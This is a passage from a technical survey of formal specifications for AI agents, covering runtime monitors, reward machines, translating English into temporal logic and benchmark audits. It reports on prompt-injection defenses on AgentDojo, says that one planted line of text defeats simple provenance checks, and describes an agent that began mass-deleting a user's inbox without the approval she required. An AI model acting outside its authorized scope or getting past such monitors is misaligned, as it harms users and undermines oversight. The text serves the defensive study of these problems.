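The systems' designers produced all these results, including those for competing systems. Li and colleagues selected and labeled the 152 runs, looking for cases in which a skill's instructions stated an enforceable rule. VIGIL's lead was very small on two public benchmarks where most violations are visible in a single call. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.2% on AgentDojo, compared with 94.1% for the language-model judge, and 96.3% on SafeAgentBench, compared with 96.0% for AgentSpec. AgentSpec's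 poor result in the table therefore applies to violations spread over several steps.

Palumbo and colleagues compared several defenses on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can hijack an agent. In every row below, the system also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
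|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with its designers' policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The FORGE policy permits an action after the model has seen untrusted content if the user asked for the action and its target comes from an acceptable source. That explains much of its advantage over the FIDES policy. But the 33.2% result may understate what FIDES can do, because the researchers ran its policy with AgentDojo's standard agent instead of FIDES's own planner, which hides untrusted content so that the agent can keep working. The simple tool filter also does well. Whether stopping the remaining 3.1% of attacks is worth losing another 11 percentage points of completed tasks depends on what the agent could damage.

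### What the trace has to record

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applied existing monitors only to recorded runs from public benchmarks. Its five general rules each require approval or consent before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, transferring money or sharing data. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

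In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate users also transfer money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The false alarms occur largely because the AgentDojo runs contain no record of approvals, so the rule "no transfer without approval" flags every transfer. A list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. The researchers consider the rules usable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking actions.

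Rules about where data came from were more selective, but an attacker could exploit them. A simple version accepted a payee whose name had already appeared in the trace. One planted line of text containing the name defeated this kind of check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the name to come from the lookup that should have produced it stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

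VIGIL has a similar weakness when a script performs several steps inside one call. In one violation that it missed, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. The trace recorded only that the agent had run the script.

Even with a complete record, whether a run satisfies a specification can depend on how its events are logged. In an example from Barke and Murali, no agent may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a file and has a sub-agent work on it. The run satisfies the rule if the log records the agent's release before the sub-agent starts, but violates it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. The specification therefore has to define how software turns a run into a trace.

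### Whether the checks help

Checks that block forbidden actions can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested four short programs, or gates, that read the database and reject certain changes. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the gates raised the success rate of the small model gpt-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repetition with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids, and 78% of the failures without gates left the database wrong without producing an error message. When a gate blocks a forbidden cancellation, the database stays correct and the agent has a chance to continue correctly.

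Almost all of the gain came from the gate for cancellations, which was right all 161 times it rejected a call. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules. With the stronger model gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates are set to allow a call if they crash, so a crash doesn't block the task, but the guarantee no longer holds for that call.

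FORGE showed a smaller gain on the same benchmark. Averaged over three models, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though one model did slightly worse on airline tasks.

Im, by contrast, found that three kinds of gate did not significantly reduce forbidden database changes, which occurred in 11.1% of runs without gates. The study covered 2,160 runs in the same two domains. The gates verified evidence before a change, returned a rejected change to the agent for correction, or stopped the run and handed it to a person. Im traced some of the runs and found that the gates rejected valid requests because they received a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. The missing information explains the wrongly blocked requests better than the forbidden changes that got through, but it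 is still a plausible reason why Im's results differ from those of Reddy and colleagues, whose gates read the database directly.

The scoring method can also change the conclusion. In Im's study, a language-model judge's two verdicts on the same run matched 98.2% of the time, but the judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Human reviewers examined 120 runs and confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change in 11. The judge accepted at least 10 of those 11, even when given the policy document. A stronger judge accepted six without the document. With it, the stronger judge rejected all 11 but also rejected most of the correct runs.

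A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was supposed to happen with whether one did. The benchmark supplied the program with the right answer for each task, an advantage no deployed monitor has.

### Defining an agent's scope

The agent that began mass-deleting Summer Yue's inbox in February 2026 broke a rule that is easy to formalize. She had told it to confirm before acting, so every deletion needed an earlier approval:

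∀m G(Delete(m) → O Approve(m)).

It is harder to determine whether the agent also left its authorized scope. Her instruction, as reported, set a condition for acting but didn't define which messages the agent could act on, how many, or how long an approval lasted. If she had approved "clean up the old newsletters", she and the agent could have disagreed about nearly every message, and no monitor could have resolved those disagreements.

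Zhu and Wang propose defining scope in a contract for the whole task. The contract lists required and forbidden states, limits on resources and time, outstanding obligations, and the permitted sequences of actions. When the agent sets itself a subgoal, changes its plan or delegates work, it has to describe the change in the contract's terms, and a checker rejects anything the contract doesn't allow. For an inbox, the contract might permit archiving up to 50 messages from a given list before six o'clock. A new subgoal to "clear the inbox" would fail the check before the agent touched any messages, because it covers messages that aren't on the list.

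In Zhu and Wang's tests, the system prevented every forbidden state in 48 cases where the agent's plan drifted from its task, and completed all 48 matching cases where the plan stayed on task. A comparison system that checked only the sequence of actions let every action through in 11 of the drifted cases, because the violations involved resources or outdated information that the sequence didn't show. The researchers prepared the cases and contracts themselves, and each had a fixed, finite set of possible actions.

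The checker can't derive a contract from an ordinary request such as "tidy my inbox", which sets no limits. The user, or a service the user trusts, has to approve limits before the agent starts.

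## Turning a specification into a training objective

A shield can stop an agent from breaking a rule, but the agent still has to learn its task. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. To train an agent on a specification, engineers must convert the formula into rewards, and a careless conversion changes which behavior is best.

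### What a reward without memory can't express

An ordinary reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Suppose a robot's state is its location in a building, and its task is to fetch coffee and then deliver it to an office. If the reward is for entering the office, a robot that arrives empty-handed gets the reward too. An extra reward for reaching the coffee machine doesn't help, because the robot can collect it again and again by stepping away and back. A policy that depends only on location also fails, because in the corridor the robot should head for the coffee machine at first and for the office later. Adding "has coffee" to the state solves both problems, because the state then contains the memory required for the task.

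Markov rewards cannot capture some tasks, even though the agent needs no memory to carry them out. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, and also considers rankings of policies and of trajectories. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the highest possible value and every other policy earns less. On a grid, no Markov reward captures "always move in the same direction", which four policies satisfy, one for each direction.

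A smaller example shows why. An agent moves between two states, can take action 1 or 2 in each, and must choose a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are therefore (1, 2) and (2, 1). If both policies are optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) are also optimal, although the task forbids them.

To find out whether such tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. Random sets of policies needn't resemble anything people want, so this doesn't show how often engineers will meet the problem. For a known finite environment, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a matching reward or establish that none exists. But *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues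 give counterexamples and no general conditions for when a task is expressible. A task can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for designers who don't know exactly where the agent will operate.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that takes events as input and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues first proposed the idea in 2018 and developed it in *Reward Machines* (2020). The machine has a starting state and may have final states that end the episode. A transition function determines the next machine state from the current one and the combination of events that occurred. A separate labeling function determines which events occurred. In the simple version, each transition gives a fixed reward. In the general version, the reward can also depend on the environment's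 state and the agent's action.

Their coffee task includes decorations that the robot must not break:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Reaches coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
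| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

In the following episode, the robot visits the office twice:

| Step | Robot enters | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | No coffee | 0 |
| 2 | Corridor | No coffee | 0 |
| 3 | Coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| 4 | Corridor | Has coffee | 0 |
| 5 | Office | End | 1 |

Steps 1 and 5 take the robot to the same place, but only the second visit pays.

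A reward machine can also express "always move in the same direction" by recording the first direction and ending the episode without reward if the agent moves another way. An automaton for a finite-trace formula becomes a reward machine if the last step of the session gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count visits without limit.

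### Learning from steps that didn't happen

The learner works on the product of the environment and the machine, in which each state is a pair such as (corridor, has coffee). A building with 100 locations and the two non-final machine states gives 200 pairs. On these pairs the reward is Markov again, so standard algorithms apply. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the total future reward from taking action a at location s in machine state u. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way toward

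r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′),

where r is the reward and s′ and u′ are the new location and machine state.

This method does not use the engineers' knowledge of the reward machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues use that knowledge to calculate the reward each step would have earned in every other machine state. When the robot enters the office without coffee, it earns no reward. The program adds a second, counterfactual experience in which the robot had coffee, the machine moved to its final state, and the reward was 1. If the value estimate for that move was 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.5, even if the robot has never held coffee. Q-learning with these added experiences still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

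The calculation assumes that the robot moves the same way in every machine state. If carrying coffee slowed it down, the added experiences would be wrong unless the environment's state also included the load.

Another of their methods splits the task into parts and learns a policy for each transition of the state machine. This method often learns faster at first, but each policy ignores what comes after its own part. For example, a robot that has to bring coffee to the office goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if one slightly farther away is much closer to the office.

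Engineers can also add intermediate rewards. Reward shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to every reward. With γ = 0.9, Toro Icarte and colleagues' program sets Φ to −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the end. The agent gets an extra 0.9 immediately if it breaks a decoration before fetching coffee, but this doesn't favor breaking decorations, because the discounted extra rewards in any episode add up to 0.9. Every Φ except the first cancels out, so the best policy stays the same.

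### What the experiments found

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, agents that used counterfactual experiences learned faster than agents trained on the product alone. Across 60 trials in the office building, they quickly learned to perform four tasks optimally. The largest difference came in a simulation of a two-legged robot with six joints, which had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points. The reward was 1,000 per lap, minus a small penalty for force.

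| Method | Result on the lap task |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual experiences | 9 laps |
| Separate policy for each transition | About 6 laps |
| Standard algorithm on the product | No better than random after 30 million steps |

The standard algorithm also received the machine state, so its failure shows that reusing experience helps beyond just having memory. But the advantage depends on the task. The researchers designed a second task to favor separate policies, in which the robot had to run to a distant point. Separate policies got it there in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experiences were unreliable and sometimes got it there in 120. An agent running toward one end of the lap course often learns something about reaching the other, but on the second task the added experiences rarely contained a reward. Both methods also need more computation per step.

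### Rewards for runs that never end

A formula such as "keep revisiting both offices" has no final step at which to give a reward. The obvious choice is a reward of 1 for each completed round, but this favors speed over reliability. Suppose one route takes a robot ten steps per round and always works. Another takes two steps per round, but half the time the robot gets locked in before completing any. The second route averages 0.25 rounds per step and the first only 0.1, even though the second satisfies the formula only half the time.

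Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a random stopping rule. They first translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if certain transitions, here the completed rounds, occur infinitely often. They allow the automaton limited nondeterminism because deterministic Büchi automata can't express formulas such as FG p. After each accepting transition, the run continues with probability ζ and otherwise stops with a reward of 1. A run that would keep making accepting transitions forever is certain to stop eventually and earn the reward. The first route therefore scores 1 and the second 0.5, exactly their probabilities of satisfying the formula.

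A run with only k accepting transitions should score 0, but it scores 1 − ζᵏ. Suppose one policy completes 20 rounds and then gets stuck, and another has an 80% chance of patrolling forever and otherwise completes none. With ζ = 0.9, the first scores 0.88 and the second 0.8, so the wrong policy wins. With ζ = 0.99, the first scores only 0.18, while the second still scores 0.8. ζ acts as a discount factor applied only at accepting transitions. Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite environment has a threshold for ζ above which the policy with the best score is also the most likely to satisfy the formula.

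Discounting by time has a similar effect. If one route reaches a goal with certainty in 100 steps and another reaches it with probability 0.5 in one step, their discounted values are γ¹⁰⁰ and 0.5γ. The certain route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.993, so an agent trained with γ = 0.99 learns to take the riskier route.

Hahn and colleagues' method gave the correct maximum probability in 21 models, the largest with 122 states. When some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ is enough in principle, but Q-learning can still go wrong in practice if ζ is low. In one model, a path with many accepting transitions led to a dead end, and with a low ζ Q-learning gave it as high a value as the correct path. The estimate for the dead end fell to its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. The threshold also depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner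 isn't given.

### How a tiny probability changes the best policy

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) use a four-state example to prove that no discount factor works in every environment for the specification "eventually reach the goal". In a numerical version of the example, a robot can either take a passage that leads to the goal with probability 0.99 and otherwise traps it, or wait at a door that leads to the goal and opens with probability q at each step.

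| | q = 0 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the goal through the passage | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chance of reaching the goal through the door | 0 | 1 |
| Best policy for "eventually" | Passage | Door |

Raising q, the chance that the door opens, from zero to one in a million reverses the correct choice. A discounted reward can't reproduce this reversal. To be correct at q = 0, it must give the passage a higher value than the door by some fixed amount. When the door almost never opens, any reward that comes after it opens is discounted to almost nothing, so the values hardly change and the passage still has the higher value. The proof covers every discounted reward machine, and even rewards that depend on the whole history in ways no finite machine could record.

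Replacing the discounted total with the long-run average per step solves the problem for reaching a goal and for avoiding a bad state. For "infinitely often", Alur and colleagues show that no average-reward machine that reads only the events works in all environments. They leave open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could work for every LTL formula. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites a later paper that, according to its title, gives an optimality-preserving translation to average rewards.

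The formula may also misstate what people want, since few would want a robot to wait a million steps on average to avoid a 1% risk. If the formula instead required reaching the goal within 1,000 steps, the robot would have only about a 0.001 chance of succeeding through the door, so the passage would remain the best choice and small errors in q would hardly matter.

### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

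In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove that a learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance only if the LTL formula's truth is always decided within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee need only hold with high probability, and the number of samples may depend on the size of the environment and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. No such guarantee is possible for "eventually reach the goal" or "never enter the trap".

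Their argument uses two environments that differ only in which action is the good one. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. In the second, the actions are swapped. Otherwise nothing happens, so until the agent sees one of these rare transitions it can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

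N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.05, that is 22 samples if p is 0.1, 2,302 if p is 0.001, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed rose as p fell.

The result concerns guarantees across all environments, so an algorithm can still do well in a particular one. Developers can also add information, such as that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, in which case the lower bound in this example is 230 samples. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) instead considers only environments without maximal end components, which are regions where an agent can stay forever. For software agents, the easiest solution is often to limit the length of each session. If every session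 ends after 50 tool calls, "No sending before approval" is settled within 50 steps.

### New formulas and unreliable events

A policy trained with one reward machine is of little use with another, because the same machine state can mean "has coffee" in one and "has mail" in the other. To follow many specifications, an agent needs a description of the current one in its input. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained each network on ten tasks that involved touching colored balls in different orders, but they tested it on the same ten. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) cites DeepLTL, a 2025 method for training an agent to satisfy complex LTL formulas across many tasks. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee and to fetch mail might follow a new formula that combines them in an unfamiliar order. A formula that mentions an event the agent has never encountered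 is much harder to follow, because it doesn't describe how to bring that event about.

Reward machines also depend on correct event labels. If a camera wrongly reports a coffee pickup even once, the machine moves to "has coffee" and stays there until the episode ends, so an empty-handed visit to the office receives a reward of 1 and training reinforces it. As with "eventually" formulas, even a low error rate per step can make such a mistake likely over a long episode. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses the related problem of inferring the machine from unreliable labels.

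The agent can instead keep a probability for each machine state. Suppose the coffee machine works half the time, and the camera reports a pickup in 95% of successes and 10% of failures. After a report, the probability that the robot has coffee is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. A policy that receives this number can learn when a second look is worth the time. The probability helps the robot choose its actions, but computing the reward still requires a reliable way to determine whether the coffee arrived.

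### Using the robustness value as the reward

For requirements on measured quantities, engineers can use the robustness value as the reward, as in the firefighter and medic experiment. This reward is higher for a near miss than for a complete failure, whereas the agent in the coffee example gets no reward until the delivery.

The robustness value of an "always" formula is the lowest margin over the run, but reinforcement learning adds rewards up. If a robot that must keep its distance from people receives its margin as a reward at every step, large margins at some steps can offset a violation at another, so a run with a violation can score higher than a run without one. Giving the minimum as a single reward at the end ranks the runs correctly but leaves the learner without feedback until then. Engineers can instead store the lowest margin so far in the state and, whenever it falls, give the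 robot a penalty equal to the drop. Without discounting, the first margin and these penalties add up to the minimum. This again adds memory, but as a number instead of a machine state.

Training also maximizes the average over runs, which can favor a policy that violates the formula more often. For example, training would have favored the one of Lindemann and colleagues' steering networks that left its path more often. Yang and colleagues likewise list the temporal logic rewards that Li, Vasile and Belta proposed in 2017 among objectives not known to converge to LTL.

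Robustness values are most useful for guiding the learner, but the policy to keep should be chosen by the share of runs that satisfy the formula. For a task with several stages, a reward machine can enforce their order, and shaping can provide intermediate feedback without changing which policy is best.

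## Translating intent into formulas and checking the result

An agent trained on a formula learns whatever the formula rewards, even where the formula is wrong. Most requirements start as English sentences, and translating them into logic can introduce mistakes.

### One sentence, two formulas

Suppose someone tells a delivery robot, "Don't enter parking lot 2 until you have visited house 4." The first step in translating this, which researchers call lifting, is to find the phrases that will become predicates. Replacing them with the placeholders p and q leaves "not p until q".

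Lifting is harder when different words refer to the same thing. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) give the example "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there." A translator has to recognize that "it" is the asset and "there" is 24th Avenue. They also report that GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually", which the formula depends on, when rewriting a sentence with placeholders. Their method leaves the sentence intact and has a smaller model label each word with the number of the predicate it belongs to.

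The next step is grounding. For the robot, p could mean that its GPS position is inside the boundary of lot 2, and someone has to decide whether cutting across a corner counts. Grounding also has to map people's words to the names in the software. In VLTL-Bench, a benchmark from *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), "look for the glass for alcoholic beverage" should become search(wine_glass).

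The translator then has to choose the temporal structure. Most language models write the formula one symbol at a time. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse et al., 2026) instead uses a small model to answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. A program then assembles the formula from a catalog of patterns. The result is always well-formed, but the method can only produce formulas that the catalog covers.

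The word "until" in the robot's command suggests ¬lot U house, which also requires the robot to visit house 4 at some point. The speaker may have meant only that the robot must visit house 4 before entering the lot, if it enters the lot at all, which is ¬lot W house. The catalog by Schön and colleagues uses "until" for this pattern, while the one by Dwyer and colleagues uses "weak until".

Software can find a run that separates two formulas by searching for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. Here,

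(¬lot W house) ∧ ¬(¬lot U house) is equivalent to G(¬lot ∧ ¬house),

so the formulas differ only on runs in which the robot never goes to either place.

| Run | ¬lot U house | ¬lot W house |
|---|---|---|
| Street 5, house 4, lot 2 | satisfied | satisfied |
| Street 5, lot 2, house 4 | violated | violated |
| Street 5 forever | violated | satisfied |

The person who gave the command can resolve the ambiguity by deciding whether the last run is acceptable, without reading either formula.

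### What the accuracy scores measure

Published accuracy figures for translation vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report some of the lowest in *NeuroNL2LTL*, where they trained a translator on requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices.

| Test | What the translator receives | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
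| English and colleagues, translation only | Sentence with placeholders already inserted | Formula equivalent to the reference | 100% |
| English and colleagues, grounding only | Phrases to match with known conditions | All of a sentence's predicates correct | 13.0–68.6% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirement and a definition of each predicate | Well-formed formula | 93.7% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | The same | Formula equivalent to the reference | 27.8% |
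| Schön and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Command and a list of available predicates | Formula equivalent to the reference | 74.0–97.2% |

(The first two rows give the best method's results on three sets of sentences.)

English and colleagues argue that the near-perfect scores of earlier translators did not account for grounding. The translator that scored 100% with placeholders had also scored 94.9% or more on four older datasets. When they combined it with the best available lifting and grounding, accuracy fell to between 46.2% and 60.1%.

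Even those figures look too high. In the warehouse sentences, the best grounding method got every predicate right only 13.0% of the time, so it is hardly plausible that 46.2% of the finished formulas are correct. The end-to-end figures almost exactly match the results of another test, which checks whether a formula correctly classifies two traces, one that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. A formula can pass that test with a wrong predicate. If it has "cup" in place of "wine glass", the mistake has no effect on traces that contain neither.

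Quansah and Bonnah compared their system with older general-purpose models. The best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 15.4%. They also examined 100 formulas that looked plausible but differed from the reference. In 41, an operator applied to the wrong part of the formula, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 had the wrong temporal operator, and one of the most common substitutions was "weak until" for "until". Some of those may have been fair readings of the English, but they all counted as errors.

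Current frontier models do much better on the tests with available scores. Schön and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra once each on three sets of sentences. The models scored 91.0% and 88.5%, respectively, on commands for a delivery robot, and 97.2% and 96.2% on commands for a mine rover, which combine up to three requirements from 11 families. Nested formulas about colors were harder, at 74.0% and 73.3%. Schön and colleagues' own model, small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, scored 80.0%, 95.4% and 66.3% on the three sets, respectively, after training for each task.

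These tests make grounding easy because the models receive the available predicates, and "street 5" in a command corresponds to a predicate called street_5. The scores therefore don't measure how well the same models would translate Quansah and Bonnah's requirements, or an office policy that uses several names for the same thing.

### Learning a formula from example runs

Sometimes people can show what they want more easily than describe it. Neider and Roy survey methods for mining LTL formulas from example traces. In the basic version, a person labels some traces as acceptable and others as unacceptable, and a program looks for a short formula that is true of the first group and false of the second.

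A short formula can fit all the examples without expressing the intended requirement. Suppose someone wants "no sending before approval" and provides two acceptable runs, "approve, send" and "draft, approve, send", and one unacceptable run, "send, approve". The formula ¬send fits all three, but it only requires that the first event not be a send. Adding "draft, send, approve" as an unacceptable run rules this formula out. The formula GF send still fits, because on a finite trace it means that the last event is a send, and only the acceptable runs end that way. Adding "approve, send, draft" as an acceptable run rules out GF send too.

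A program that infers a formula from example runs can't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the examples have to vary in all the irrelevant ones. Unacceptable runs are especially useful because, without any, a formula that accepts every possible run fits the data perfectly. But logs of a working system usually contain few labeled failures.

### How well people read and write formulas

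All these methods rely on a person to confirm the result, and people aren't good at this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 participants to validate STL specifications. Their accuracy was 45%, and they tended to approve invalid specifications. Participants did no better with English text or a tree diagram than with the formula.

Training has not clearly helped. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning, in which people work through problems themselves. Average accuracy was 65%, and people who had active learning, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than people who had none.

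People also make mistakes when writing formulas. Greenman and colleagues found that errors with LTL cluster in translating English into formulas. Common mistakes include leaving out an outer "always" and treating "until" as "weak until". Members of the same group have since built LTL Tutor, a program with exercises that target such misconceptions. It could help engineers who write formulas regularly, but it is less useful for a hospital manager who has to approve one specification a year.

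Quansah and Bonnah's system can translate a formula back into English, which could help that manager, but a natural explanation can bring back the ambiguity that the formula removed. Both formulas for the robot's command could become "Stay out of lot 2 until you have visited house 4", and the speaker would probably approve either one. Quansah and Bonnah's intermediate language avoids this ambiguity by writing "weakly until", but most readers wouldn't understand that phrase. A concrete run, such as the robot driving along street 5 forever, makes the difference between the formulas easier to see.

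### Checks on a finished formula

Software can check a formula for several kinds of fault before anyone relies on it. It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least additional information.

| Check | Question | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can the formula be true, and can it be false? | A contradiction, or a formula that rules nothing out |
| Vacuity | Does each part of the formula affect the verdict? | A trigger that never occurs |
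| Realizability | Could any system guarantee the formula? | A demand that depends on something the system can't control or know |
| Example traces | Does the formula accept good runs and reject bad ones? | A wrong operator, or one that applies to the wrong part |
| Mutation | Would a small change to the formula alter any verdict? | Gaps in the set of examples |
| Independent formalization | Does a second translation mean the same thing? | A misreading, or an ambiguous sentence |

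Satisfiability checks take little effort but catch only crude errors. Quansah and Bonnah report that testing for malformed, contradictory and trivial formulas caught only 28.4% of their system's wrong outputs. Their other figures suggest about 19%, since 72.2% of all outputs were wrong and only 13.8% of all outputs failed these tests.

A vacuity check can reveal a grounding error. Suppose that after a user rejects a draft, an email assistant must not send anything until the user approves:

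G(reject → (¬send W approve)).

The mail program, however, records a rejection as "decline", so the predicate reject is never true. The trace "draft, decline, send" therefore breaks the rule but satisfies the formula. A vacuity check replaces the part after the arrow with "false". The new formula, G(reject → false), requires that reject never be true. The trace satisfies this formula too, so the ban on sending had no effect on the verdict. Correcting the name gives G(decline → (¬send W approve)), which the trace violates because the assistant sends after the rejection without a new approval.

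Vacuous satisfaction is sometimes expected. A rule about what to do in a fire, for example, should hold vacuously in most runs. Vacuous satisfaction suggests an error when the rule's trigger never occurs in any test, including tests designed to cause it.

A formula can be satisfiable but unrealizable, meaning that some traces satisfy it but no system can guarantee it. For example, G(brake ↔ X obstacle) requires a car to brake exactly one step before each obstacle appears, which no car can guarantee without knowing the future. The same problem occurs in ordinary programming. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) describes a task that asks for a rational root of an odd-degree polynomial. The polynomial x³ + 2 has a real root but no rational one, so no program can meet a specification that requires an exact root. For LTL, checking realizability is as hard as synthesis.

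Mutation tests the examples as well as the formula. If the only examples for the robot's command were the first two runs in the earlier table, changing "until" to "weak until" wouldn't change either verdict. Those examples can't distinguish the two formulas, so someone would need to add the last run. Engineers can also alter the system, for instance by making the assistant send without approval. If the altered system still satisfies the formula, the formula is too weak.

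### Eighty faulty references

Comparing independent formalizations is the most demanding check in the table, and the best evidence for it comes from an audit of CLEVER. This benchmark contains 161 small programming problems in Lean, a language in which software can check mathematical proofs. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification. An AI system reads the description, writes its own specification and tries to prove it equivalent to the reference. It also writes a program and tries to prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed every step for more than one problem.

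Sosso and colleagues gave all the problems to coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. When an agent couldn't prove two specifications equivalent, it had to report whether one was wrong or whether both were defensible. The Claude agent's results, combined over three runs, were:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Error in the reference specification | 80 |
| Error in a supplied helper function | 1 |
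| Agent's specification proved equivalent to a sound reference | 65 |
| Agent's specification and reference both defensible, but not equivalent | 13 |
| No valid specification from the agent | 2 |

Many of the errors are slips in writing logic. In 15 problems, the reference had P ∧ Q where it needed P → Q. The same slip in temporal logic would turn "every request is answered" into G(request ∧ F answer), which requires a request at every step. In 12 others, missing parentheses made Lean group parts of a formula in a way the writer hadn't intended. The 21 problems in the largest group had the wrong meaning altogether.

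The finding of 80 errors is well supported. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of them, although it had reason to defend its benchmark. The agents based on GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, whose verdicts didn't determine the list, together flagged 77 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper. At least one case is debatable, since Sosso and colleagues call the reference's reading of problem 27 defensible. The audit may also have missed errors, because the CLEVER team reviewed only the findings it received.

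An earlier study that tested CLEVER's specifications on generated inputs found far fewer faults, flagging 18 specifications. Writing a program and proving it correct did not reliably expose faults either. The Claude agent produced verified programs for 34 of the 81 faulty problems, because a program can satisfy a wrong specification.

The agents seem to have written better specifications than the people did. The share of problems for which an agent produced at least one arguably valid specification ranged from 87.0% (Kimi K2.5) to 98.8% (Claude). These percentages are weaker evidence than the list of errors, because each agent judged the validity of its own specifications and a problem counted if any of the agent's runs succeeded. In their first runs alone, the Kimi agent reached 75.2% and the Claude agent 91.3%. Sosso and colleagues inspected the Claude agent's work for evident errors and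 found its judgments reliable.

### When both readings are fair

Equivalence to a reference is a good test only if the text has one correct reading and the reference captures it. One CLEVER problem asks for dates in the format mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether single-digit months and days are acceptable. One specification might accept "3-7-2025" and another reject it. Both are reasonable, but nobody can prove them equivalent, so a benchmark that has only one of them as its reference will mark the other wrong.

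Better instructions did not solve this problem. Sosso and colleagues gave the agents guidelines, example inputs and test cases, which reduced the Claude agent's own errors from 10 to 2, but the number of its specifications that matched the reference also fell, from 59 to 56. They then had the agent specify every admissible reading it could find for the 105 problems it hadn't matched. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference. Faulty references caused many of these failures, but even on problems with sound references, the extra readings added only four matches. The differences mostly concerned unusual inputs, such as negative numbers where the description assumes positive ones.

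Two specifications can also be equivalent without either being right. CLEVER's test has the form

∀f ((∀x P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x Q(f, x))),

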